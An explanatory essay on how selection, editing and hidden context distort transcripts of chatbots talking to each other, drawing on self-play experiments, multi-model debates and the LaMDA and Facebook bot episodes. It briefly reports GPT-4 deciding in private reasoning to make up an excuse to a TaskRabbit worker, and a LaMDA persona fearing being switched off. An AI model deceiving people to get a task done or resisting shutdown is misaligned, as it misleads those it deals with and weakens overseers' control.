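A transcript in which two chatbots write "I recognise you" would be more informative if we also knew how often they write it, which other models do the same, and whether it still happens with a different partner. A program can find out by running many conversations unattended. A patient relayer could too, but 200 conversations of 30 turns each would require copying and pasting 6,000 messages, and that covers only one model.

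Researchers also build harnesses for control. They can start every conversation from the same text, keep a complete log, and repeat the run as often as they can afford, then change one thing and run it all again.

### Two Claudes with nothing to do

The phrase "spiritual bliss attractor state" comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4, a document Anthropic published in May 2025 describing how it tested the model. The card gives figures for the kind of conversation Fish described, which began with an open invitation such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of these conversations, the two copies soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. By turn 30, most conversations had moved on to effusive thanks and then to themes like cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji or messages made of blank space.

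Ko and Geiping apply the 90% figure to this whole progression, but in the card it covers only the turn to philosophy. Anthropic gave no percentage for the mystical ending and wrote only "most".

Anthropic also counted words in 200 of these conversations. "Consciousness" appeared in all of them, 96 times on average, and "eternal" in all but one. Nobody could have calculated these figures from the transcripts already online.

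The emoji counts show how misleading a single conversation can be. Opus 4 used the spiral emoji an average of 15 times per conversation, but mostly because one conversation contained 2,725 of them, a figure Anthropic noted was not a typo. That was about nine-tenths of the total for all 200 conversations, and more than four-fifths of the conversations contained none. If a relayer had happened to get that one conversation and posted it complete and unedited, it would still have given readers the wrong idea of Opus 4.

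Anthropic also ran the experiment with the copies able to end the conversation at any point, which they usually did after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other warmly, but they typically stopped before the emoji and the silence. So the bliss depended at least partly on the conversation continuing. A person relaying the messages might never consider that their decision to keep pasting affects what happens later.

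### What makes an ending an attractor

In the mathematics of systems that change over time, an attractor is a state, or a group of states, that a system approaches from many different starting points and then stays near. For example, a marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom. By analogy, the ending of a conversation is an attractor state only if conversations with different beginnings keep reaching it. One transcript has only one beginning, so it can't establish that its ending is an attractor, however strange that ending is.

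The 200 conversations are only moderate evidence on this point, because they all opened with versions of the same invitation. Anthropic's automated audits were a better test, because they gave Opus 4 a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13% of those conversations drifted into bliss within 50 turns. In one, Opus 4 began by describing a criminal network with darknet nodes and cryptocurrency laundering, and ended with "The gateless gate stands open." Still, a task was usually enough to keep the model out of this state.

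Nobody has established why it happens. Ko and Geiping cite the blogger Scott Alexander's suggestion that each copy sends back a slightly stronger version of its partner's leanings. Even a weak leaning could then become overwhelming. If it grew by 10% a turn, it would be about 17 times as strong after 30 turns.

### How the endings changed from one Claude to the next

In April 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of several Claude models in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Each model had 200 conversations of 30 turns with a copy of itself, each starting from some version of the instruction "You may act freely in this open-ended context". Since the procedure was the same for every model, any difference in the results comes from the models or from chance.

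It is easy to estimate how much chance could matter. If a behavior appears in a share *p* of *n* independent conversations, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way. The share was below 5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, a difference too large to be due to chance.

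| Model | Most common topic | A typical ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | consciousness (72%) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | consciousness | spiritual bliss (32%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | the conversation itself (50%) | single emojis (about 65%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | single emojis (66%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | whether the exchange is a performance (46%) | single emojis (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | uncertainty (50%) | circular talk about being unable to stop (55%) |

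*A dash means that Anthropic's text gives no figure. The figure for how Haiku 4.5 ends is a chart reading from* Open-Ended Self-Interactions*.*

The bliss ending stopped appearing from the 4.5 generation onward. A rare behavior can be missing from 200 conversations by chance, but one that occurs in more than about 1.5% of conversations would have at least a 95% chance of showing up at least once. Average emoji use fell from 1,306 per conversation with Opus 4.1 to 0.2 with Opus 4.5.

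An attempt to reproduce a blissful 2025 transcript with Opus 4.6 would therefore probably fail. Like Bowman's trouble with the backrooms style, that failure would not be proof of a hoax.

The topic figures are less solid than the endings because they depend on how someone sorts the conversations. In Anthropic's example of Opus 4 raising consciousness, the model opens by asking what kind of "consciousness or experience" the other copy has. In the example of Mythos Preview raising uncertainty, the model asks, "What's your experience like right now?" These questions are nearly the same, and *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* also puts about 30% of Mythos Preview's conversations under introspection. So the newer model may still be interested in its own mind, but it seems to raise the subject more doubtfully, and the doubt is labelled as uncertainty. Anyone with the full logs could sort the conversations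 again under other headings, but Anthropic's card contains only excerpts.

Self-play matched ordinary use in one respect. Anthropic's staff noticed that Mythos Preview tends to wind down chats with humans earlier than they expect, even when it seems engaged. When one user pointed this out, the model ended its reply mid-sentence and then confirmed that it had done so on purpose. In self-play, two copies with this habit spent their last turns saying goodbye and remarking that they couldn't stop. The match suggests that the odd endings don't come only from leaving two models alone together, though one match doesn't make self-play a reliable guide to everyday behavior.

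Anthropic describes the differences as distinct "personalities" and asks whether they are anything more than trained habits of style. The comparison can't answer that question. It also can't explain why bliss disappeared, since successive models differ in many ways at once. Anthropic's later cards may not help either, because the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and the July card for Claude Opus 5 list no section on self-play in their tables of contents.

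### Twenty topics, and where the debates end

Anthropic's experiments involve one company's models, which talk only to themselves. Ko and Geiping ran debates with models from several companies, in both self-play and mixed-play, on topics ranging from the death penalty to Pokémon Go. The system prompt placed each model in a "vibrant online discussion forum" and told it that it intrinsically believed one side.

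Comparing debates about zoos with debates about corporate tax required a measure of how similar two replies are apart from their topic. This measure was built in three steps.

1. An embedding model, which is a program that represents the meaning of a text as numbers, turned each reply into a list of 384 numbers. Replies with similar meanings get similar lists, so each reply becomes a point in a space where distance stands for difference.
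2. From each point, they subtracted the average for its topic. This removed most of what the replies shared just because they were about zoos.
3. They took the final reply of each debate as its endpoint. Each model then had a cloud of endpoints from its self-play debates, covering the different topics.

If a model has its own characteristic way of ending up, its cloud should sit apart from the others. Their basin separation score compares the distance to the nearest other model's cloud with the spread of the model's own:

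S(A) = d²(A, B) / W(A)

Here W(A) is the average squared distance from A's endpoints to their centre. B is the other model closest to A, and d²(A, B) is the average squared distance between an endpoint of A and an endpoint of B. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 4.08, and Nvidia's Nemotron scored lowest, at 1.50.

Ko and Geiping take a score above one to mean that the nearest rival lies beyond the model's own spread, and they stress that every model passes. Unfortunately, no model could fail. If D is the distance between the centres of the two clouds, the same score can be written as:

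S(A) = 1 + (W(B) + D²) / W(A)

The score can't fall below 1, because nothing in the fraction can be negative. Two models with identical clouds would score 2. Four of the eight models score less than 2, including Nemotron and Claude Opus 4.5. The nearest rival of all four is Gemini Flash, whose endpoints are packed unusually tightly, and a compact rival also lowers the score. The low scores therefore don't prove that these four models lack regions of their own, but the score alone can't support the claim that each model has one.

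The endpoints grouped only weakly by model, with a score of 0.066 on a measure that runs from −1 to 1. Randomly shuffling the labels showed that this grouping was very unlikely to be chance.

Their reruns are more persuasive. The clouds might have come from the roles, since a model that has to oppose zoos may simply be playing an angry person. To check this, they replaced "supporter" and "opposer" with two neutral "discussants", and the conversations still began together and moved apart into regions by model. They also repeated some of the debates with three different random seeds (numbers that set the sequence of random draws, unrelated to seed prompts), and the repeats ended in similar places. They present both results mainly as graphs, and the second covers only selected settings, but a person relaying messages by hand would struggle to do either check.

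It is less clear whether these regions are attractors. If they were, a debate's starting topic should matter less as the debate went on. Debates on different topics did become more alike between the first turn and the last for Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5, but they grew further apart for the other five models. Ko and Geiping therefore write of broad "attractor-like basins". In most of their debates, the recurring feature is a manner of speaking. Nemotron, for example, escalated to slogans that it repeated word for word, while GPT-4.1 nano kept paraphrasing one bland sentence about responsible students.

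In one of their examples, a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 ended with "A moment of quiet appreciation", "Stillness shared" and finally "Here." Anthropic had found no bliss endings in that generation of models, but it was counting all-caps affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, and might have missed a quieter version. Anthropic's conversations also opened differently. Its rate of zero applies only to that definition and procedure, and a single transcript from another procedure is enough to show that something similar can still occur.

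### Which model pulls which

When two different models debated, they usually ended closer together than their self-play endpoints were. The distance was 23.6% smaller on average, and 68% smaller for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, both from OpenAI. Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended very slightly further apart.

Those figures leave open which model moved. Perhaps they met in the middle, or perhaps one stayed put and the other came to it. To find out, Ko and Geiping used the self-play debates as a baseline. They drew a line from model A's self-play endpoint on a topic to model B's, and measured how far along it A had moved when it debated B:

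α(A with B) = (m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

In this formula, s_A and s_B are the two self-play endpoints and m is where A ended when it debated B. A pull of 0 means A did not move towards B's usual ending, and 1 means it moved the whole distance in that direction. Subtracting one model's pull from its partner's shows which moved further towards the other.

Claude Haiku 4.5 moved the least towards its partners on average, with a pull of 0.266. In the table, a lead of 0.5 means that the partner moved further towards Haiku than Haiku did towards the partner, and that the difference was half the distance between their usual endings.

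| Haiku's partner | Haiku's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 0.538 | 0.432 to 0.639 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.507 | 0.451 to 0.570 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.484 | 0.365 to 0.603 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.263 | 0.139 to 0.399 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.042 | −0.089 to 0.180 |

Ko and Geiping write that Haiku dominates all its partners, but the interval for Qwen includes zero, so the result doesn't show which of those two dominates. The most malleable model, GPT-4.1 nano, had a pull of 0.665, but it debated only GPT-4o mini. It may be easy to influence in general, or only by a closely related model. One pairing, Qwen and Grok, appears in the results in both orders, and Qwen leads by a similar amount each time (0.227 and 0.264), which is reassuring.

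Statistical bias is another reason not to take the pulls at face value. Most self-play debates were apparently run only once per topic, and chance affects where any single run ends. When a run ends unusually far to one side, a rerun's ending and the partner's ending both tend to be closer to the middle. The formula would therefore show some pull even if the partner had no effect, and it would show more for models whose endings vary a lot between runs. This is unlikely to explain Haiku's lead over Gemini Flash, because Gemini's endings vary much less than Haiku's across topics, and probably across reruns too. If anything, the bias should have made Haiku look more movable than Gemini.

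The text also shows which models influenced others. A judge model classified what each reply did, such as rebutting, conceding or commenting on the conversation. In self-play, commentary on the conversation made up about 33% of Haiku's argumentative moves, compared with 12% for Qwen. When other models debated Haiku, their share of commentary rose by an average of about 15 percentage points over their self-play level. Flattery spread similarly from Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen.

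In a debate about banning phones in schools, for example, Haiku asked whether the two models had "actually stress-tested this consensus" or were just reinforcing it. Gemini Flash Lite called this "a critical metacognitive insight" and began analysing the conversation too. The comparison with self-play suggests that Haiku does this habitually and Gemini Flash Lite tends to go along with it, but someone who read only this transcript might think that the two AIs had become aware of their situation together.

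Coyne's pond conversation also looks more ordinary compared with these results. In Ko and Geiping's debates, rebuttal became rarer and agreement much more common over the turns. In the last three turns, about half of what GPT-4o mini did was social filler such as thanks, compared with about 11% for Grok 4.1.

A model can thank its opponent without changing its position, so after every turn the researchers asked each model how far it agreed with statements about the topic. Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to drift towards neutral whichever side they argued. Some GPT models that started as opponents became more supportive, while Grok remained strongly supportive throughout. The GPT models may have been agreeable rather than persuaded. Still, Coyne's doubts about whether AI responds to arguments rested on a single debate, and someone who relayed one debate using Grok would have come away with a very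 different impression from someone who used GPT.

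## How choosing conversations and excerpts changes what they show

Those two relayers would also have had to decide whether their debates were worth posting, and people seldom post a conversation in which little happens. Riley Goodside, who was well known for experiments with prompts, did post about one on January 8, 2023. Goodside (2023) had copied messages back and forth between two Claudes and called it a "failed experiment" because the result was "boring", even after a third Claude was brought in to intervene. The post still included the one funny moment, when the third Claude told the other two to touch grass (internet slang for going outside). Someone replied that they had tried the same thing with several models over the years and never found it as interesting as they had hoped.

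A transcript can mislead even when every word is genuine. If Goodside had posted only the joke, readers might have concluded that Claudes are good company for each other. A relayer chooses which replies to regenerate, when to stop and which passage to quote. Many people then decide independently which attempts to share. The effect of these choices can be roughly estimated.

### Thirty bits of choice

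Suppose a relayer generates four versions of every reply, passes on the best one, and does this for 15 replies. The pseudonymous writer janus, whose blog posts *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation* introduces, made texts with OpenAI's GPT-3 in a similar way, using a tool called Loom to branch through alternative outputs. janus counts the choices in bits, where one bit is a choice between two options:

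bits = turns × log₂(options per turn) = 15 × log₂(4) = 30

Thirty bits correspond to 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible sequences of choices. The published conversation is one of these.

Suppose each of a model's replies is equally likely to take the conversation a little further into mysticism or bring it back down, whatever came before. The chance of 15 mystical replies in a row is then 1 in 32,768. If a relayer can choose from four versions of each reply, at least one version will be mystical 94% of the time, so they can get all 15 in about 38% of attempts. They can do this without writing anything or giving the models any hints. They may pick the mystical replies only because they find them most interesting.

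In this example, picking made the outcome about 12,000 times more likely, far less than a billion times. The 30 bits measure how much room the relayer had to choose, so they set an upper limit on the relayer's influence. A relayer who generated four versions each time and always kept the first would have had no influence.

A count of attempts can also be too low if it includes only those that led to the published conversation. Say a relayer gets a good conversation on the first try, runs a hundred variations that all turn out worse, and posts the first one. Readers should treat it as the best of 101, even though the model produced it without any help, because the relayer would have posted whichever conversation was best.

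Software can also select which text readers see. *Are Language Models Deprived of Electric Sleep?*, a blog post about writing with GPT-3, lists "Best of: 18" among its settings. This option made OpenAI's system generate 18 continuations and return only the one whose words had the highest average probability under the model. Readers don't see the other 17, so the text has been selected even if no person chose it. This setting favours text that is typical of the model, whereas people usually pick what surprises them.

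### Stopping at a good moment

A relayer can pass on every first draft untouched and still shape the result by deciding when to stop. Suppose 5% of replies contain a striking line, such as a declaration of friendship. If the relayer always stops after 30 replies, the last one will be striking 5% of the time. If the relayer instead stops as soon as a striking line appears, or after 30 replies if none does, the conversation will end on one far more often:

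1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

The models are equally likely to produce such a line under both rules. But under the second rule the line comes at the end, where it looks as if the whole conversation was leading up to it. This is a particular problem for claims about attractor states, because they are about how conversations end.

Stopping a conversation early can also hide how it would have ended. According to *Where does Sonnet 4.5's desire to "not get too comfortable" come from?*, two models with no particular instructions will usually fall into a loop, elaborating on the same thing in ever grander language. In the post's example, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 begin with the nature of consciousness and escalate until they are writing about "cosmic comedy" and consciousness giggling at itself. A relayer who got bored after a few turns would have published a fairly thoughtful exchange about consciousness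 instead of evidence that the models were stuck. This could happen even if the transcript were accurate and the relayer had no view about AI.

Relayers also abandon conversations that start badly, so the ones they keep look livelier from the first line. Coyne's rule for the pond conversation was to stop once only pleasantries were left. The rule is easy to state, but it guarantees that a conversation ends in pleasantries unless the relayer gives up earlier.

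### Quoting the best parts

In September 2020, the Guardian published an essay by GPT-3 about why humans have nothing to fear from AI. In a note at the bottom, which Mind Matters (2020) quotes, the editors explained that GPT-3 had written eight essays and that they had chosen to "pick the best parts of each". They had also cut lines and paragraphs and rearranged some of them. Choosing one of the eight essays to run whole would have taken 3 bits of choice. Choosing each of, say, ten paragraphs from any of the eight would have taken 30 bits, before any rearranging. The editors said that this was no different from editing a human's op-ed. The work may have been similar, but readers of a human's op-ed aren't usually trying to find out whether the writer can hold an argument together.

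The most famous edited transcript is from 2022, when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine and a collaborator interviewed LaMDA, one of the company's language models, about whether it was sentient. Lemoine (2022) presented the result to colleagues as a single interview in *Is LaMDA Sentient?*. According to a methods section at the end, it combines nine conversations, four that Lemoine had on March 28 and five that the collaborator had on March 30. The chat page didn't show which models were behind the persona they talked to. Lemoine and the collaborator shortened the material, sometimes reordered exchanges, and edited some of their own questions. They say they kept LaMDA's wording, but sometimes joined several replies into one when they had only been telling it to continue.

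In the interview, LaMDA says it sometimes goes days without talking to anyone and starts to feel lonely. In its next reply, it says that humans feel lonely after days of separation, and "I don't have that separation". This apparent contradiction may come from LaMDA or from the editing, and readers can't tell which from the interview alone. The question between the two replies is marked "[edited]", and according to the memo, such edits mostly occur where the authors joined text from different conversations.

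Joining the conversations can also hide contradictions. Lemoine and the collaborator found that LaMDA's personality varied from one conversation to another, and they asked in the memo whether each personality should count separately. The interview, however, shows one fairly steady character who fears being switched off and regularly meditates. Nine separate transcripts would have shown how steady that character was, which is surely relevant to whether LaMDA was sentient.

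Lemoine was more open about this than most people who post transcripts. The memo marks the edited questions, links to the full conversations and gives the hours colleagues could use to find them in Google's logs. In the public version's shorter introduction, Lemoine says that the interview took several sessions and that the authors edited their own prompts, but does not mention the cuts or reordering.

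### Facebook's negotiating bots

LaMDA's interviewers did their editing by hand. In 2017, an excerpt from a fully automated exchange misled far more people.

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) taught chatbots at Facebook to haggle over books, hats and balls. Each bot had its own private values for the items, totalling 10 points, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. The bots first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. They then practised against another bot, and training reinforced whatever had led to a good score. The score depended only on the deal, so training did not reward the bots for sticking to English. When the researchers let both bots learn from this practice, the bots' language drifted away from human language.

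The drift produced the lines that made the project famous. Lewis's slides about the work, *Deal of No Deal?*, show one bot writing "i can i i everything else" and another writing "balls have zero to me to me to me". According to a later slide, the remedy was to let only one of the two bots learn and to keep mixing in training on human dialogues. The paper reports 4,086 simulated conversations from this stage.

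Facebook's June 2017 announcement, *Deal or no deal*, explained the problem and the fix weeks before the story spread widely. It also reported that the finished bots spoke English well enough that most people who negotiated with them didn't notice they were bots.

Then a magazine article printed a few of the garbled lines. BOOM's *How the story of Facebook shutting its AI after bots invent own language unfolded* traces how they spread from there to technology sites and into headlines about Facebook shutting down its AI. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) reports that by August 1, the Sun was asking "Are machines taking over?" and an Australian television channel had declared an "artificial intelligence emergency". Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, objected in a post quoted by Netimperative that changing the parameters of an experiment is not the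 same as shutting down AI.

The excerpt was authentic, since it came from a program that copied every message perfectly, and it does show that two bots can drift into gibberish under that kind of training. But it was a poor guide to the project, because it came from a version that the researchers had already corrected. A careful harness can't prevent misleading excerpts, since people choose them after the program has finished.

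A harness gives people more replies to choose from. Suppose one reply in a thousand is eerie. Someone who relays a single conversation of 30 replies has about a 3% chance of getting one. A researcher who uses a harness to run 200 such conversations gets 6,000 replies and can expect about six eerie ones. An eerie quotation from a large experiment is therefore weaker evidence of how the model usually behaves than the same quotation from someone who ran one conversation and would have posted it whatever it contained.

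Averages can mislead in the same way if they cover only some of the conversations. In negotiations with people, Facebook's most heavily optimised bot averaged 8.0 points out of 10 in the deals it closed, compared with 6.2 for a bot that only imitated humans. But the optimised bot haggled so hard that it closed only 57.2% of its deals, compared with 76.5% for the imitator. When failed negotiations were counted as zero, the optimised bot averaged 4.6 points and the imitator 4.7. The optimised bot still outscored its human partners, who averaged 4.2, partly because they also got nothing when talks failed. Lewis and colleagues report both averages, so readers can see that the optimised bot outscored the imitator only when failed negotiations were left out.

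### Three hundred people try it

In the cases so far, the person choosing what to show knew they were doing it. Selection across many people is harder to deal with because it can happen even when everyone involved is honest.

Suppose a behavior has a 1% chance of appearing in any one conversation, and 300 people each run one. The chance that at least one of them sees it is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

That person posts the whole conversation, unedited. The other 299 got nothing worth posting, so readers see one remarkable transcript and none of the failures.

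If you don't know whether a model does something in 20% of conversations or only 1%, the likelihood ratio measures how much the evidence should change your mind. It is the chance of the evidence if the rate is 20%, divided by its chance if the rate is 1%. Multiplying your earlier odds in favor of the 20% rate by this ratio gives your new odds.

| What you learn | Chance at a 1% rate | Chance at a 20% rate | Ratio |
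|---|---|---|---|
| A conversation picked in advance shows the behavior | 1% | 20% | 20 to 1 |
| Someone among 300 saw it, and everyone who sees it posts | 95% | almost 100% | 1.05 to 1 |
| Someone among 300 posted it, but only a tenth of those who see it post | 26% | 99.8% | 3.8 to 1 |

*Each person runs one conversation, and the conversations are independent.*

If you began with even odds, the conversation picked in advance would make you about 95% confident in the higher rate. The post from the crowd of 300 would make you only 51% confident, even if the transcript were identical.

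The ratio is higher in the table's last row because a rare behavior that few people post may never be seen publicly. This only holds when few people try. If 3,000 people try and a tenth of those who see the behavior post it, the ratio falls back to about 1.05. Popular chatbots have far more than 3,000 users, although nobody knows how many of them have ever connected two chatbots.

Several posts showing the same behavior are better evidence than one, provided you know how many people tried. You would expect to see the behavior three times in 300 attempts if it occurs 1% of the time, but also three times in 15 attempts if it occurs 20% of the time. The posts also need to be independent, and they won't be if the second and third people copied the first person's prompt.

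People with a low opinion of these models also choose which conversations to share. A screenshot of a chatbot failing at an easy task spreads well too, and it is no better as evidence of how often the chatbot fails. Goodside's post was unusual because it reported a result that didn't support anyone's argument.

### How much a blank result proves

It would be just as wrong to conclude from a few boring conversations that the interesting ones are flukes. If a behavior fails to appear in *n* independent runs, the highest rate that is still compatible with this, at the usual 95% level, is:

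highest rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a behavior never appears in 20 runs, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 14%. A model that drifts into bliss in one conversation out of eight could therefore show no sign of it in 20 attempts. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 runs without the behavior, which is more than most people would be willing to relay by hand.

The runs also have to be separate draws. At a temperature close to zero, 20 runs from the same opening may produce nearly the same conversation each time, so a sceptic who reports 20 failures may have found only one.

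### What selection can't undo

People who publish relays can fairly reply that selection doesn't weaken the evidence that a model can behave in a certain way, as long as the transcript is authentic and complete. If that is all a reader wants to know, having 300 people search for examples even helps.

The transcript must be complete to support an existence claim, because such a claim includes the conditions under which the behavior appeared. The LaMDA memo supports the claim that LaMDA produced each reply in the published interview somewhere in nine conversations, but not the claim that it held that conversation, which never took place as published.

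Regenerated replies are still the model's own words, so picking the best of four doesn't make a conversation inauthentic. But with enough redraws, a person could get a model to produce almost anything, so "Claude can do this" would be true of nearly every behavior and no longer informative. The sensible solution is to include the selection in the claim and say that Claude can do this when someone chooses the best of four replies at every turn.

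To support any stronger claim, the relayer has to publish more than the conversation. The most useful addition is a count of all attempts, including abandoned ones and regenerated responses. "I tried this nine times and this is the seventh" takes a few seconds to write and turns an anecdote into a rough estimate. *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, a discussion of early amateur research on that model, includes proposals to publish some runs in which the model fails and to measure how reliably a technique works.

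A stopping rule keeps the relayer from ending a conversation at a convenient point, but only if they set the rule before the first message. The rule can be to stop after thirty turns or once both models have said goodbye, though in the second case the goodbyes are not a finding, because the rule required them.

Publishing full logs lets readers judge the excerpts for themselves. The statistician Andrew Gelman gave similar advice about *Are Language Models Deprived of Electric Sleep?*, recommending that all the prompts and outputs be published so that readers could tell the human's contributions from the model's. A relayer's logs should also include the rejected replies. A relayer who finds that too much trouble could pick two points in the conversation, generate five more replies at each and print all ten. If an article has room for only one excerpt, the writer can choose it at random.

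None of this helps with the 299 people who posted nothing, since no individual relayer knows that they exist. A reader can address this by treating the post as a tip, running the same setup again, and counting only the new conversations. In 20 new runs, a behavior with a true rate of 20% would fail to appear only about 1% of the time, while one with a rate of 1% would fail to appear 82% of the time. So 20 runs can usually tell these two rates apart, although they can't rule out a rate in between. The new runs are best done soon, because companies keep replacing their models. The Claude that bored Goodside in January 2023, for example, is no longer available to the public.

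## What each model was given to read: cuts, lost context and hidden layers

Running a setup again only works if you know what the setup was, and a published transcript leaves much of that out. In symbols, a reply is a random draw that depends on the model's whole context:

reply ~ P(reply | context)

The vertical bar means "given". A reply can be very likely given one context and very unlikely given another, so nobody can judge whether a reply was strange without knowing what the model had read. People who read a relay see a single conversation and naturally assume that both models saw it too.

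With a clean harness, both models read nearly the same conversation, because their histories contain the same messages with the roles swapped. Anyone can open the second model's history to see what it had read before its seventh reply. In a loop like Zhang's, however, only the first model gets the opening message. Many current models also reason privately before they answer, and a harness normally passes on only the answer.

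Even the researcher may not have a model's private reasoning. According to Anthropic's developer guide *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1*, reasoning is always on for that model, and by default the API returns it as empty blocks. The program sends these blocks back with the next request so that the model can build on its earlier reasoning, but the other model never receives that reasoning and the log doesn't contain its text. In the TaskRabbit test, GPT-4 decided in its reasoning to make up an excuse, and a relayer who copied only its messages to the worker would have had no record of that decision.

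### How two windows drift apart

A relay has all of these differences and adds more. The simplest cause is partial copying. A relayer may stop copying a long reply a line early, or skip the closing question because it looks like filler. Copying can also damage the formatting, as when Lopez's paste lost a symbol and some list numbers. A lost column in a table or a lost indent in code can change the meaning.

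People who relay messages between models usually leave out attachments and search results. If ChatGPT reads five web pages and summarises them, Claude gets only the summary and can't check it against the pages. If the summary mentions an attached chart, Claude doesn't get the chart either. In *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the system prompt for its chat app dated November 9, Anthropic tells Claude that a person who mentions a file may have forgotten to upload it, so Claude would probably reply that it can't see a chart. A reader who can see the chart in the published version may think Claude is being obtuse.

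A relayer who regenerates a reply can also leave the two models with different conversations. Suppose the relayer pastes ChatGPT's reply into Claude, dislikes where the conversation is going, and has ChatGPT write a new version. Unless the relayer also replaces the old version in Claude's window, the published transcript can match only one of the two windows.

### A question that never arrived

One missing sentence can make a model look bad. In a hypothetical example, a relayer has two chatbots, A and B, discuss honesty for five turns. A first writes that a chatbot should admit when it is unsure. B agrees, but adds that people stop listening to a chatbot that hedges constantly. In the third turn, A accepts this and ends by asking, "Have you ever hidden something from a user?" The relayer misses that sentence when copying the message. B responds to everything it received, and suggests saving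 warnings for cases where a mistake would be serious. In the fifth turn, A writes, "I notice you didn't answer my question."

If the relayer publishes the conversation from A's window, B will appear to change the subject when A asks about deception, and A will appear to catch it doing so. But both models responded sensibly to the context they had. Continuing the relay could make the record more misleading, because B might truthfully reply that there was no question, and readers would take that for a lie.

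Rough numbers show how seriously to take this possibility. Suppose that B ignores one direct question in 100, and that the relayer accidentally cuts one closing question in 50. When a question goes unanswered, the odds that the relayer lost it are:

(1/50) / (49/50 × 1/100) ≈ 2 to 1

These rates are invented, but in general, the more reliably a model answers questions, the more likely it is that an odd silence comes from the copying. A relayer can check in seconds by looking at B's window, but readers can check only if the relayer publishes both windows.

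### What the app adds

Comparing the two windows catches copying errors, but chat apps also give models text that neither window displays. Anthropic publishes much of this text in *System Prompts*, which explains that the company updates the app's prompts periodically and that these updates don't apply to the API.

Some of the instructions in these prompts could easily affect a relay. The April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 included an instruction to avoid emojis unless the person had asked for them or had just used one. In a relay, Claude's use of emojis would therefore depend partly on its partner's. Anthropic treated celebratory emojis as one sign of bliss in its self-play experiments. If someone relayed two copies of Opus 4.7 through the app and saw few emojis, this rule might be the reason.

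That prompt and the November one for Opus 5 also instruct Claude not to prolong a conversation when the user seems ready to stop, so Claude should let the other model go if it says goodbye. A relayer who sees a conversation end in good wishes could easily conclude that the models had run out of things to say, when one of them had been told to let it end.

The published prompts are also incomplete. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations that its published prompt didn't mention. Claude described rules for using the tool and said they came from a separate layer of instructions, which also contained notes about memory and past chats. A model's account of its own context can be wrong, but Claude's answer was specific, and Willison concluded that Anthropic had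 left out crucial portions of the prompt.

Memory makes the context different for every account. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* for August 25, 2026, Claude's memory is on by default for the Free, Pro and Max plans. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT may list its sources under a reply, but OpenAI warns that the list can be incomplete and leaves it out of shared links. Shaffer Shane and colleagues trust shared links because users can't alter them. A link can prove that a relayer copied ChatGPT's words correctly, but it doesn't show whether an old chat or email influenced those words.

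Memory also makes it harder to repeat a relay. If someone runs the same conversation 20 times in one account, later runs may draw on earlier ones and so may not be independent. Two ChatGPT windows in the same account could also draw on each other. ChatGPT users can avoid most of this by starting in an unpersonalized temporary chat.

In long chats, Anthropic adds a "long_conversation_reminder" to the end of the person's message to help Claude keep following its instructions, according to the prompt of April 16, 2026. The November prompt still mentions it. In a relay, the reminder comes directly after the other model's words. If that model has been writing about eternity and Claude's next reply is more sober, readers who don't know about the reminder will credit the other model with the change. Anthropic's description doesn't include the reminder's wording or how long a chat has to be before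 it appears.

Sometimes the app has a different model write the reply. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for possible misuse. If they flagged a request, for example about cybersecurity or biology, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that it would always tell the user. A relayer who copies only the replies will omit that notice. The substitute may also have less context than the model it replaces. Earlier models can't read Fable 5.1's private reasoning, so the API removes it before they take over and, by default, doesn't tell the developer.

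ChatGPT can switch models in response to emotional content. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on September 2, announced that some sensitive conversations would soon go to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch happens message by message and that ChatGPT will name the active model when asked (reposted in Willison, 2025). By October, OpenAI was using the router to respond to signs of acute distress (OpenAI, 2025).

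In a relay, a partner model that writes about loneliness or despair could plausibly trigger this router. A transcript labelled with one model's name might then contain replies from two models. The relayer could ask ChatGPT which model is active, but the question and answer would then be in ChatGPT's context and not in its partner's.

Apps can also shorten a chat's history, though few relays are long enough for this to matter. On paid plans with code execution enabled, Anthropic has Claude summarise earlier messages when a chat approaches its context limit. For Claude Haiku 4.5 that limit is 200,000 tokens, or about 500 messages of 400 tokens each. The limit for Opus 5 is five times as high.

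### The same questions through the app and the API

Researchers can't list everything an app adds, but they can measure the total effect by asking the same questions through the app and through the API. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) did this in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, testing seven systems from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of questions. Six test general knowledge and reasoning, and the others test social bias, factual reliability and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

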